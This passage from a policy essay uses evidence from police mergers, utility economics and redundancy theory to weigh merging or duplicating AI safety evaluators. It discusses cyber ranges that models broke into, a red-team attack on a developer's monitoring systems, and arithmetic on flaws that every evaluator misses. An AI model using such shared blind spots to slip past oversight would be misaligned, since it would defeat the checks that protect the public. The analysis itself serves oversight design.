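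Underreporting is less of a worry for car theft and burglary than for most crimes, because victims often need a police report to claim insurance. But someone whose cheap bicycle is stolen may not report it if the nearest station is two towns away, so the flat figure for total theft could hide an increase in minor thefts.

Some thieves may also have crossed town boundaries. Blesse and Diegmann repeated the analysis with comparison towns in the neighbouring state of Hesse, well away from the border. The estimated effect on car theft was larger, and car theft also rose in towns next to those that had lost a station. Their main estimate may have been too low because the closures also affected some of the comparison towns.

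*Police infrastructure, police performance and crime* (2025) examines a much more drastic programme of closures, in which more than 70 per cent of stations closed. The average distance to the nearest station doubled and the police took longer to respond, but police presence at the remaining stations rose by 80 per cent. An average across the whole area would combine residents whose local station gained police presence with those whose station closed.

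### Chile keeps one force and divides the map

Chile's national police force, the Carabineros, tried something close to the opposite of London's reform. Between 1998 and 2013 it divided 150 municipalities into smaller zones, seven each on average, and permanently assigned officers to each zone. The municipalities averaged about 101,000 residents, so a typical zone had roughly 14,000 people. It had about 31 officers, somewhat more than each of the three towns beside Indianapolis, which had similar populations.

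*Effects of geographic specialization on police effectiveness* (Barrios-Fernández, García Hombrados and Pérez-Parra, 2025) compared municipalities that adopted the plan early with those that adopted it later, using police records and an annual survey of more than 25,000 urban households. The share of households that had suffered a crime in the past year fell by 10 percentage points, or 36 per cent. Trust in the police rose by 12 points, and arrests increased even though crime fell.

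Crimes reported to the police fell by only 14 per cent, probably partly because people reported more of the crimes they suffered once they knew and trusted their local officers. Suppose residents of a town report half of its 1,000 crimes a year. If crime falls by 36 per cent, to 640, and reports fall by 14 per cent, from 500 to 430, residents are now reporting two-thirds of crimes. This is only an illustration, because the survey and the police records covered different sets of municipalities and counted different things. But it shows how police records can understate an improvement, just as they can exaggerate one when people stop reporting crimes.

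Some municipalities also received more officers and vehicles. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues found improvements whether the increase was large or small, but extra resources without the new zones did not help. Their survey analysis used 46 municipalities that adopted the plan and only one that never did, so it depends heavily on the assumption that early and late adopters would have followed the same trends without the plan.

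### How this changes the conclusion of the 1970s

Researchers in the 1970s showed that larger police forces did not reliably give better or cheaper service, and later evidence mostly supports this. Boylan found that mergers had no clear effect on crime and probably raised total spending, and Canadian officials did not see the savings they had expected. Closing a local station seems to have made some crimes slightly more common.

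Later evidence makes it harder to argue that small forces do better because they are small. Compton benefited from replacing its own department with a huge one. Chile benefited from assigning officers to small, permanent areas, although they all belonged to the same national force. Ostrom's group had suspected that small forces succeed partly because their officers know the residents. The Chilean results support that explanation and suggest that a large force can get the same benefit if it organises its officers this way.

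Control of the police is a separate matter. Unlike Speedway, residents of a Chilean zone could not replace their police chief. Casey's criticism of London was also about accountability. Compton gave up direct command of its police but could still refuse to renew the contract.

None of these studies used a comparison group to test a merger of whole forces, which is what the American reformers proposed and the Home Office is planning. Scotland merged its eight forces within 18 months, as the University of Dundee notes, which left no unmerged Scottish force to compare with the new one. The English and Welsh reorganisation may take up to eight years. If some forces merge well before others, researchers could compare the two groups, provided the Home Office keeps the crime survey and the recording rules the same throughout.

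### What an evaluator merger would have to measure

Suppose a government merges three AI evaluators into one institute. The three reported 120 serious flaws in frontier models in their last year, and the institute reports 80 in its first. Like the fall in London's calls, this drop could be good or bad news. Models may have become safer, or the institute may be looking less hard. The old evaluators may have reported many of the same flaws, so their 120 reports covered only 80 different ones. Outside researchers may also have stopped sending tips because they knew no one at the institute.

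To tell these apart, the government would have to start measuring before the merger. It could use one definition of a serious flaw throughout, count each flaw once and record how many hours of testing each model received. It should also require the institute to publish results for every model in the same format as before. Otherwise the record could look better after the merger simply because it had fewer entries, as happened when cities disbanded their police.

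The government would also need some evidence from outside the institute. Boylan used health statistics, and the Chilean researchers used a household survey. For AI, security firms and hospitals could report harm from models already on sale, though their reports would reveal little about rare catastrophes.

Planted faults would give a more direct test. Before the merger, somebody outside the institute could give the three evaluators models with 50 hidden faults. After the merger, the institute would get models with 50 new faults of similar difficulty. If the evaluators together found 30 and the institute found only 20, the institute would probably be searching less well. The test would cover only the kinds of fault its designers had thought of.

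A comparison group would be difficult to find. The government could merge the testing of biological risks first and leave cybersecurity testing unmerged for a year, but two fields and a handful of developers would provide far fewer cases than Boylan's 521 cities. The models also change so quickly that neither field is likely to follow a steady trend.

A merger of AI evaluators is easier to test than a police merger because a developer can keep a copy of an old model and give it to the merged institute, whereas the sheriff can't go back and patrol Compton as it was in 1999. If the institute's staff haven't seen the earlier reports on that model, their results would show whether they can find what the separate evaluators found.

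## Which services become cheaper with size: water, electricity, crime laboratories and model tests

Police mergers mostly failed to save the money their supporters promised. But police forces spend most of their money on staff, whereas a waterworks or a crime laboratory needs expensive equipment before it can serve anybody. An AI evaluator also needs expensive equipment to test whether a model can break into a well-defended company. The reformers may have been right that larger organizations can provide services like these for less money.

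### What a second provider costs

The simplest way to see this is to split a provider's total cost into two parts:

C = F + cq

A provider pays a fixed cost, F, however much work it does, plus c for each unit it produces. If it produces q units, the average cost per unit is F/q + c. As q grows, the average falls towards c because F is divided among more units.

If n providers split the same work and each buys its own equipment, together they spend nF on equipment, and the average cost is nF/q + c.

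Suppose evaluators run 20 tests of frontier models a year, and each test costs $0.2 million on top of the fixed cost. With invented figures for F, the cost of each test would be:

| Fixed cost of each body | One body runs all 20 tests | Five bodies run four tests each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.7 million | $2.7 million |
| $0.2 million | $0.21 million | $0.25 million |

If the fixed cost is $10 million, equal to the American institute's entire annual budget, four extra bodies add $40 million to a bill of $14 million. If the fixed cost is $0.2 million, they add only $0.8 million to a bill of $4.2 million, and a government might happily pay that for four more opinions.

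The cost of duplication also depends on the number of tests. With 2,000 tests a year instead of 20, five bodies with the $10 million facility would pay $0.225 million a test, against $0.205 million for one body. Duplication is expensive mainly when costly facilities would stand idle for much of the year. This is a real worry for AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers. But Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so evaluators may have to repeat their tests often.

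The formula leaves out the cost of managing a large organisation, which may grow faster than the organisation's output. It also assumes that each evaluator buys its own facility. If five evaluators share one $10 million facility, a test again costs $0.7 million, plus the cost of agreeing on a timetable.

### Why a laboratory differs from a patrol

In *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale*, Ostrom (1976) applied this reasoning to the police. Economies of scale are easiest to find in goods such as bread and cars, where every unit is much the same and the factory is a large part of the cost. Patrol was different because most police agencies spent 80 to 90 per cent of their budgets on staff. To answer more calls, a force had to hire more officers, and it had little fixed cost to spread. In most forces with fewer than 25 full-time officers, even the chief went on patrol.

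Ostrom also thought that large police forces had disadvantages. They had extra layers of management, and Ostrom suspected that residents of large places might be less willing to help the police. Police depend on residents to report crimes and describe suspects. This is called coproduction, meaning production that needs the active help of the people it serves.

Ostrom expected a crime laboratory to work much more like a factory. The equipment is expensive whether it analyses ten samples a year or ten thousand. A laboratory's output is also easy to count, so anyone can work out what it spends on each kind of analysis. She thought that a single metropolitan area might not have enough cases to keep a laboratory fully busy, and that the most economical size might be one laboratory for a state or even the country.

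This argument was theoretical, and she had not yet seen any figures on the cost of an analysis in laboratories of different sizes. The behaviour of police forces is consistent with it, since only the largest did much laboratory work themselves and 83 laboratories served all 80 areas her group surveyed. But forces might also have used a state laboratory because the state paid for it.

Ostrom grouped basic training, and possibly jails, with laboratories as services that benefit from size. She added homicide investigation more tentatively. Size helps there through experience rather than equipment, because detectives need many cases to become good at the work.

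Ostrom's argument about patrol also has a weakness. She pointed out that no study of police spending had found the cost per resident falling as cities grew. But large cities have more crime and may choose to buy more policing, so a higher cost per resident doesn't prove that they get less for their money. Ostrom knew this, and argued that the number of residents was a poor measure of what police produce. Arrests were no better, because a chief could order officers to make more. Even the number of solved crimes could be manipulated, since a suspect might confess to several old burglaries in return for a lighter charge. The comparisons of matched neighbourhoods therefore support her view of patrol much better than the spending figures do.

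"Cost per test" has the same problem in AI. An institute could halve it by running twice as many easy tests.

High fixed costs are a reason for many towns to share one laboratory, but they don't determine who should own it. England later answered that question with a market in forensic testing.

### Water companies gain from size, up to a point

Litres of water are easier to count than units of policing, and economists have estimated how the cost of supplying them changes with size in many countries. Saal, Arocena and colleagues (2012), in *Scale and scope economies and the efficient vertical and horizontal configuration*, reviewed these estimates. For a company with one product, the standard measure, S, is its average cost divided by the cost of one more unit. In the formula above, that is:

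S = 1 + F / (cq)

If S is greater than 1, the company has economies of scale, meaning its average cost falls as it grows. For the single AI evaluator with 20 tests, S is 3.5 when the fixed cost is $10 million and 1.05 when it is $0.2 million. A study of Canadian water and sewage utilities estimated S at 1.364 for the average utility in its sample, so supplying 10 per cent more would raise that utility's total costs by about 7 per cent.

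Most of the studies that Saal and colleagues reviewed found economies of scale for water companies of average size, but the gains shrank as companies grew. In most countries the average cost was U-shaped, so very large companies paid more per litre than medium-sized ones. The turning point varied widely. A Japanese study found that gains ran out at about 766,000 people, and an Italian one at about a million. Another Italian study, of companies that also handle sewage, found a limit of 100,000 connections and about a sixth of the volume of water.

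A U-shaped curve requires some cost that grows faster than output. To see how this works, add a coordination cost of eq² to the formula, so that the average becomes F/q + c + eq. Take the evaluator with the $10 million facility again, and let e be $25,000. A test then costs:

- $2.33 million if the evaluator runs 5 tests a year
- $1.45 million if it runs 10
- $1.20 million if it runs 20
- $1.45 million if it runs 40

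The evaluator's best size is 20 tests, but being half or twice that size raises the cost by only about a fifth. On a curve like this, being very small is expensive, but finding the exact optimum is not very important. Real curves may be steeper or flatter.

Water utilities vary widely in size, which suggests that governments have not been guided mainly by such estimates. *A Meta-Regression Analysis of Benchmarking Studies on Water Utilities Market Structure* (Carvalho, Marques and Berg, 2011) lists 25 utilities in England and Wales, which serve more than two million people each on average, and 19,300 in France, which serve about 3,300. The French average understates the size of the country's water companies, because municipalities own the pipes and treatment works but in most cases hire large private companies to run them. In the terms of the police debate, France has thousands of providers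 and a few large producers.

Saal and colleagues cite evidence that in England and Wales, where companies were already very large, further increases in size slowed productivity growth between 1985 and 2000. They infer that mergers between the large water and sewerage companies did harm. Carvalho and colleagues, however, mention one study that found economies of scale there and another that found costs rising in proportion to output. In Portugal, where many utilities were small, researchers recommended merging neighbouring utilities but warned against going too far.

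Most of these estimates come from cost curves fitted to companies of different sizes. They predict what a merger might save, which is weaker evidence than records of what companies spent before and after merging. As with the police studies of the 1970s, the large and small companies may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how far the water has to travel.

Carvalho and colleagues collected 35 estimates of economies of scale and looked for features of the studies that might explain why the estimates disagree. Samples with larger utilities tended to show weaker economies, or diseconomies, but this result was significant only at the loose 10 per cent level. They had tested eleven features at once, and with that many tests at least one would probably pass at that level by chance. When they corrected for this, the probability of seeing so strong a result by chance rose from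 8 to 78 per cent. The evidence for the U-shape therefore comes almost entirely from the individual studies that found it.

### Pipes, offices and water quality

A water company has two kinds of fixed cost, one for its network of pipes and the other for everything at headquarters, such as billing, purchasing and senior managers.

A street has only one water company because a competitor would have to dig up the road and lay a second set of pipes, and each company would then have half the customers to pay for its pipes. But merging the water companies of two neighbouring towns doesn't save on pipes, because the towns still need all the ones they had before. Unless the companies can close a treatment works or share a reservoir, most of the saving has to come from combining their headquarters.

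Economists distinguish economies of density, which come from serving more customers within the same area, from economies of scale, which come from serving a larger area as well. Carvalho and colleagues found that research on density was more consistent than research on scale, and that it generally supported economies of density. They write that larger scale saves money on administration and purchasing but adds the cost of a complicated network and possibly more bureaucracy.

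The savings from merging AI evaluators would likewise depend on whether the merger removed any equipment. If two evaluators each own a simulated network and test the same models, they could sell one of the networks after merging. Evaluators that test for different dangers would still need all their equipment and would save only on managers and accountants.

Cost estimates can also mislead if they leave out quality. A village supplier that rarely tests its water and skips a stage of treatment will look efficient if the researcher counts only the litres supplied. Carvalho and colleagues note that few of the studies in their sample measured the quality of the service. One study of England and Wales found that supplying water and treating sewage in the same company cost more than using separate companies, but the result reversed when the researchers allowed for quality.

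This probably makes small suppliers look better than they are. Meeting a strict standard requires a chemist, monitoring equipment and somebody on call when a pump fails, and a village has few customers to share these fixed costs. A small supplier that can't afford them may save money by falling below the standard. A small AI evaluator might save money in the same way, by running a shallow test and reporting that it found nothing. Comparing evaluators' costs is useful only if somebody has checked what their tests can detect.

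### Doing several jobs under one roof

A company has economies of scope if it can do two jobs more cheaply than two separate companies could. This usually happens because the jobs share something, such as a building or a billing system. Small Italian and Swiss utilities that supply gas, water and electricity together save an estimated 13 to 33 per cent, while medium-sized Swiss ones save only 4 to 15 per cent. The evidence on combining water with sewage is mixed.

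By the same logic, an institute's biology and deception teams could share secure computers and the engineers who get the best performance out of each model. The utility figures suggest that small evaluators would gain most from this. But *Economies of Scale and Scope in Network Industries*, a Cambridge paper on British water, points out that separate firms can also obtain economies of scope by trading with one another. The choice then depends on whether writing and enforcing the contracts costs more than governing a merged company. Renting a computer is easier to put in a contract than an engineer's skill at getting a model to perform.

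### What happened when American power companies merged

Electricity companies provide the before-and-after evidence that the water estimates lack. More than 75 mergers took place among American power companies between 1994 and 2002, involving half the customers of the investor-owned companies. *Industry Restructuring, Mergers, and Efficiency* (Kwoka and Pollitt, 2007) tracks 73 companies that deliver electricity to homes and businesses from 1994 to 2003, comparing those that merged with those that didn't. Federal rules required the local companies to keep reporting their costs separately and in the same format after a merger, a record that was missing when American cities disbanded their police.

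Kwoka and Pollitt gave every company an efficiency score for each year by comparing it with a blend of the best performers. A company with a score of 0.8 could in principle have done the same work with 80 per cent of the inputs.

Kwoka and Pollitt found that the buyers in mergers were no more efficient than companies that stayed out of them, while the companies they bought had been better than average. After the merger, the acquired companies' efficiency scores fell back towards the average. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if mergers worked as their supporters say, with efficient companies buying inefficient ones and improving them.

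Some of that fall might have happened anyway, because a company that has had a few unusually good years is likely to do less well in the next few. That would make the mergers look worse than they were. But it doesn't explain why the buyers were so ordinary, and it is no reason to think that the mergers saved money. The American Public Power Association, whose members are publicly owned utilities that compete with the companies in the study, helped to fund it. Kwoka and Pollitt also mention an earlier study of British electricity distributors whose productivity grew faster after mergers, but regulation became tougher at the same time.

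One of the American mergers shows why savings may have been hard to find. In 1999 Boston Edison and a company serving Cambridge and southern Massachusetts merged to form NStar. NStar promised to save about $660 million over ten years, or 13.7 per cent of operating expenses. But its divisions still served separate territories, and each needed its own wires.

Power stations did better. Demirer and Karaduman (2024), in *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, studied 505 deals between 2000 and 2023, in which 3,515 generators changed owners. They used hourly records of each generator's fuel use and electricity output. Fuel makes up 79 per cent of operating costs, so the amount burned per unit of electricity is a good measure of efficiency, and a company can't improve it by raising prices.

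On average, generators became 2 per cent more efficient after a sale. Efficiency rose by 5 per cent when the power station's direct owner changed, but it didn't improve when only the ultimate parent company changed.

Demirer and Karaduman found that about three-quarters of the gain came from running each generator better, and the rest from running it more steadily. They found no gain from dividing production better among all the owner's generators, which is the benefit that depends most directly on owning many of them. The new owners didn't spend more on equipment, but 55 per cent of the power stations had a new manager within a year.

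Size may still have helped indirectly. The gain was 4.1 percentage points higher for buyers larger than the median, and 5.8 points higher for buyers that had bought many power stations before. Large and experienced owners may know more about running power stations.

This also helps reconcile the two studies. In the typical merger that Kwoka and Pollitt examined, a local company kept its territory and identity under a new parent, and Demirer and Karaduman found no improvement from such changes. Putting three AI evaluators under one director, without changing their staff or methods, would resemble the NStar merger. Letting an excellent evaluator take over the daily work of a poor one would be more likely to succeed. However, the gain would come from the excellent evaluator's skill, and a training course might achieve some of it.

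### Which evaluation tasks have high fixed costs

The tasks below run roughly from the lowest fixed cost to the highest.

| Task | What the evaluator pays for first | What each further test takes |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended probing of a public product | An account and some practice | A tester's time |
| Attack on a particular safeguard | A list of forbidden requests and experts to judge the answers | Testers' time, or computing if software makes the attacks |
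| Exam with unpublished questions | Experts to write and check the questions | A little computing, until the questions leak |
| Audit of a developer's practices | Time to learn how the company works | Weeks of reading and interviews |
| Attack on a simulated company network | Months of design, building and security work | Computing, and staff to study what the model did |

Open-ended probing is the closest thing in AI to a police patrol. A hundred people can try to get past a chatbot's safeguards with hardly any equipment, and putting them in one organisation would save almost nothing. It might raise costs, because somebody would have to manage them.

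Audits of company practices are also mostly labour. METR needed one person for three weeks to attack Anthropic's monitoring systems. But an auditor has to learn how each developer works, and this fixed cost arises once for every pairing of auditor and developer. If two auditors each take three developers, they incur it six times in total, the same as a single auditor with all six. If both auditors examine all six, they incur it twelve times.

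### A test that took five months to build

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an evaluator builds for a model to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find.

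OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

So the 23 successful attempts cost roughly $7,000 in model usage, if the medians are a fair guide. If, for illustration, ten people worked on the range for those five months at a cost of $150,000 a year each, building it would have cost $625,000, or about $27,000 for each success. AISI also had to pay staff to set up the runs and study the results, but building the range would still cost far more than testing one more model. A second institute that built its own copy would spend another $625,000 to repeat a test that the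 first could run for a few hundred dollars plus staff time.

Evaluators already spread these costs across models. No model completed AISI's earlier range, "The Last Ones", until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also plans to test other developers' models on its newer ranges, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

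But a range can go out of date before its builder has spread the cost over many evaluations. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI tested them on it, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Once every leading model passes a test, it can no longer show which of them is the most dangerous, though it can still show how quickly and cheaply each one succeeds and when weaker models catch up. If the institute has to build a harder range every few months, F is closer to an annual running cost than to a single investment. That strengthens the case for building each range only once, but it also means that a central builder needs continued funding.

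Expensive equipment does not guarantee the right answer, either. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. Only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap harness, software that surrounds a model and guides its work, closed the gap between the models. The ranking therefore depended on software that a small team could have written, even though the network was the expensive part of the test.

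The cost of a cyber range does not require a single institute either, because evaluators can rent one. SpecterOps, which helped to build AISI's ranges, advertises dozens of ready-made ones on its sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. It also hosts ranges for customers and builds new ones to order. The sales page is not a reliable guide to the ranges' quality. A range with many customers also has more chances to leak, and developers could then train their models on it.

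Some private evaluators have also built costly tests of their own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from three sets of cyber tests, one of which uses real software and hardware. On the hard challenges in that set, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 39 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 17 per cent, and neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. These tests could therefore still measure a stronger model, which Zero Energy could not, so paying for both did not simply duplicate the same test.

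### The developer as coproducer

From 10 to 13 November, before the public release, AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Only OpenAI could supply that version, so AISI could not have run the test alone. A tester with an ordinary account would have encountered the safeguards and learned more about them than about the model's capabilities.

Some evaluations need more help from the developer than others. Someone probing a public chatbot needs only an account and a promise that the company won't close it. Someone testing a model's full abilities needs an early copy without safeguards and enough time to use it. In four days, an evaluator can finish only two 42.6-hour runs one after the other, so anyone testing a slow model has to run many attempts at once. An auditor of company practices needs even more, including internal records and employees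 who will explain them.

Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer does grant deeper access, it can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator without early access must wait until the model is on sale, even if it has excellent testing facilities.

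Coproduction is harder with a developer than with residents because the developer's interests may conflict with the evaluator's. Someone who reports a burglary usually wants the police to solve it. A developer may want to know about flaws in its model but still prefer that nobody else finds out, or that the tests finish before the launch date. Each evaluator also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, a cost that doesn't appear in the evaluators' accounts. A comparison of one evaluator with many has to include this cost, or using many will look cheaper than it is.

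It isn't clear that a larger evaluator would get more help from developers. Ostrom expected residents to cooperate more readily with a small force whose officers they knew, and an auditor who works in a developer's office every day may build similar trust. But a large public institute's verdict carries weight with customers and ministers, which gives developers a reason to cooperate with it, and a legislature could give it the power to demand what it needs. That power could make a company hand over a model or a document, though it is much harder to make an engineer mention an odd result that no one thought to ask about.

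## Do overlapping evaluators find more?

Having a second evaluator test the same model for the same danger costs money and takes more of the developer's time, so it makes sense only if the second evaluator finds flaws the first one missed. The police research can't show whether it would, because the forces in the 80 metropolitan areas rarely duplicated each other's work. The best-known argument for duplication comes from engineering, and a political scientist applied it to government in 1969.

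### Landau's defence of duplication

Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that airliners are reliable because they are redundant, meaning that they have more than one way to do an essential job. The paper opens with an emergency landing his plane made after something went wrong with its rudder. When he asked the pilot how he had managed to steer, he learned that the pilot had compensated with other features of the aircraft.

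Many administrators, by contrast, wanted a government in which no two units did the same work. Landau thought this made sense only if every unit was perfectly reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing that quotes Landau at length, shows how demanding that condition is. If a process has 100 steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the whole process succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

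Vincent Ostrom defended agencies that offer similar but distinct services. Landau went further and defended agencies that do the same job, so his argument is more useful for deciding whether two evaluators should test the same model.

Landau took the mathematics from John von Neumann, who had asked whether anyone could build a reliable machine out of unreliable parts. *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) describes parts that each perform a simple logical operation but have a small probability of giving the opposite answer. Von Neumann found two ways to build a reliable machine from enough of these parts. Landau concluded that the chance of failure falls exponentially as an organisation adds backups, so a few may be enough.

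The political scientist Jonathan Bendor later used car brakes as an example, in a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

### What three evaluators miss

Suppose three evaluators each miss 30 per cent of a model's flaws, independently of one another. In a model with 1,000 flaws, the first would miss 300, the second would miss 90 of those, and the third would miss 27 of the 90. All three together would therefore miss 2.7 per cent of the flaws.

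The multiplication works only if a flaw that one evaluator missed is no harder than average for the next one to find. That is unlikely if they all use similar methods. Suppose that 20 per cent of flaws are invisible to every method in use, and that each evaluator still misses 30 per cent overall. For every 100 flaws:

1. Each evaluator misses all 20 of the invisible ones.
2. It misses 30 altogether, so it also misses 10 of the 80 visible ones, which is 12.5 per cent of them.
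3. If the evaluators miss visible flaws independently, all three miss 0.125³ of the 80, which is about 0.16 of a flaw.
4. Together they miss 20 + 0.16, or about 20.2 per cent of all the flaws.

With *p* for the share that each evaluator misses, *s* for the invisible share and *n* for the number of evaluators, the general formula is:

missed by all = s + (1 − s) × [(p − s) / (1 − s)]ⁿ

| Number of evaluators | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 20% of flaws are invisible |
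|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% |

Each evaluator's record is the same in both columns, so you can't tell from the records which column applies. But the third evaluator finds more than six extra flaws per 100 in one column and about one in the other.

A mediocre tester with a new method can find more of the remaining flaws than another good tester with the old method. Suppose two evaluators have missed 21 of every 100 flaws, including 20 that the usual methods can't detect. A third evaluator of the same kind would find about one of the missed flaws. A tester whose new method finds only a quarter of all flaws, but is equally likely to find any of them, would find about five.

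The invisible flaws are an example of common-cause failure, in which a single weakness makes several supposedly independent checks fail together. Jones (2025), a NASA engineer, recommends reducing it by using different technologies and manufacturers, and by keeping the parts of a system separate, without shared controls, power or location, though shared weaknesses may remain even then. For AI, this would mean evaluators with different methods, staff and software. *When failure is an option* (Downer, 2009) argues that aviation regulators who think in terms of redundancy can misjudge its effects. A government that knew only that three evaluators had passed a model would have no reason to assume 2.7 per cent rather than 20.2.

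Evaluators can also report flaws that aren't real. If each of three independent evaluators wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless behaviours, at least one will flag about 14 per cent. A government could require two of the three to agree, which would reduce false alarms to less than 1 per cent. But if each evaluator misses 30 per cent of real flaws, this rule would miss 21.6 per cent of them (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), so most of the benefit of having three evaluators would disappear. It makes more sense to investigate every report, even one that the other evaluators can't confirm at first.

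### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Overlapping evaluators can also help estimate how many flaws remain through capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose evaluator A finds 40 flaws in a model, evaluator B finds 30, and 12 flaws are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40, or 30 per cent. If B is equally good at finding the flaws that A missed, its 30 flaws are also 30 per cent of the total, so the total is 100:

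estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / shared flaws = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves 42 of the estimated 100 that neither evaluator found. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the number of shared flaws. If the evaluators had happened to share 8 flaws instead of 12, the estimated total would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75.

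Shared methods make the estimate too low, because both evaluators tend to find the same easy flaws. Suppose a model really has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard. A finds 35 easy flaws and 5 hard ones, while B finds 25 easy flaws and 5 hard ones. We would expect them to share 17.5 easy flaws and half a hard one, or 18 in all. The estimated total is (40 × 30) / 18, or about 67. Together they have found 52 different flaws, so they would believe that about 15 remained when the true number was 48.

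Flaws that neither method can detect are an even bigger problem, because they don't appear on either list. If the model also had 500 of these flaws, the estimate would still be 67.

The estimate can also be too high. If A tests mainly biology and B mainly cybersecurity, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. The overlap will also look too small if they describe the same flaw in different words and nobody notices. So the method needs two evaluators with the same assignment and a common definition of a flaw.

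Evaluators A and B also have to search without seeing each other's results, because B's list would otherwise include flaws that A had pointed out. They could give sealed lists to a third party, which would compare them and pass all the findings to the developer. Today's confidential contracts mostly prevent this. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good auditors are. The assessors could also collect the lists.

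### When evaluators leave the work to each other

We have assumed so far that each evaluator works as hard in a group as it would alone. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, drops this assumption. In Ting's mathematical model, a political leader decides how many agencies should do a job. Each agency chooses how hard to work and may not share the leader's goals. Several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the work to the others.

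Evaluators would have to become much less diligent to cancel out the benefit of overlap. If one diligent evaluator misses 30 per cent of flaws, two evaluators who miss flaws independently do worse together only when each misses more than 55 per cent. If 20 per cent of flaws are invisible to both, that limit falls to about 48 per cent. Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators work less hard when they know that others are testing the same model.

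Ting also found that duplication can help a leader whose agencies have different aims from hers, but helps less if even one agency largely shares her aims. Duplication may be unnecessary if she can take the job away from an agency. A government that fully trusts its own institute therefore has less need of a second evaluator to guard against bad faith. But a loyal institute can still overlook things, which was Landau's concern. And the threat to take away the institute's job works only if the government can tell that the institute is doing badly, which may require a second evaluator.

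Researchers have debated the same problem for guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why more guards might mean less security: a single fault could affect the whole system, guards could leave the work to their colleagues, and people who felt better protected could take more risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's reasons, including the single fault. The simulation shows that these problems are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

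Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, adds that guards may stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cites some evidence, partly from interviews, that the tighter security regulators ordered at American nuclear plants after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had harmful side effects. But he concludes, as Sagan had acknowledged, that this is a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards.

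AI developers, as well as evaluators, may take more risks when more evaluators check a model. Suppose a developer's own testing misses 20 of every 100 flaws, and a single outside evaluator misses 30 per cent of those, so that 6 remain. The developer then learns that three evaluators will check the model, and cuts its own testing until it misses 50. If the three together miss 20.2 per cent of those, about 10 flaws remain, and the model is less safe than it was with one evaluator. To prevent this, a government could require developers to keep up their own testing however many outside evaluators check their models.

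More evaluators may also mean more paperwork. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) found that in partnerships between government and private companies in China, contractors' compliance costs tended to rise when government agencies had redundant roles.

### Overlapping governments and a shared tax base

Many Americans pay taxes to several local governments, such as a city, a county, a school district, a fire district and a library district, each with its own budget. *Piling On* (Berry, 2008) argues that these bodies overtax residents for much the same reason that fishing boats overfish a lake. Each district gets the full benefit of its own spending, but all of them share the damage to the tax base.

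Elections don't necessarily stop this. The people who care most about libraries are the most likely to vote in library board elections, and turnout of 2 to 5 per cent is not unusual in these districts. In a city government, the library would have to compete with the fire service for money.

Berry tested the idea with 2002 data from 2,910 counties. He had no national map of the districts' boundaries, so he estimated overlap from the number of single-purpose taxing bodies per municipality in each county. Counties with four such bodies per municipality raised an estimated $137 to $402 more per resident than counties with one, after he allowed for income, population and other differences. That is roughly 10 to 25 per cent of the $1,486 per resident that the median county raised.

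Higher spending might have led people to create more districts, rather than the other way round. To check, Berry used differences in state laws on setting up local governments, and in separate estimates the number of districts each county had in 1972. The effect remained. He also tested four other explanations:

- Districts might exist to pay for expensive construction. But day-to-day spending was higher where there were more districts, while construction spending showed no clear link.
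- Counties with more districts might offer more services. They didn't, and they spent more on the services that nearly all counties provide.
- Cities might use districts to get round legal limits on their taxes. But the effect was, if anything, smaller in states with strict limits.
- Districts might fit their boundaries to what local people want, so that residents are willing to pay more. But districts with the same boundaries as a city or county had about the same effect as others. This check is weaker, because boundary information was missing for 36 per cent of special districts.

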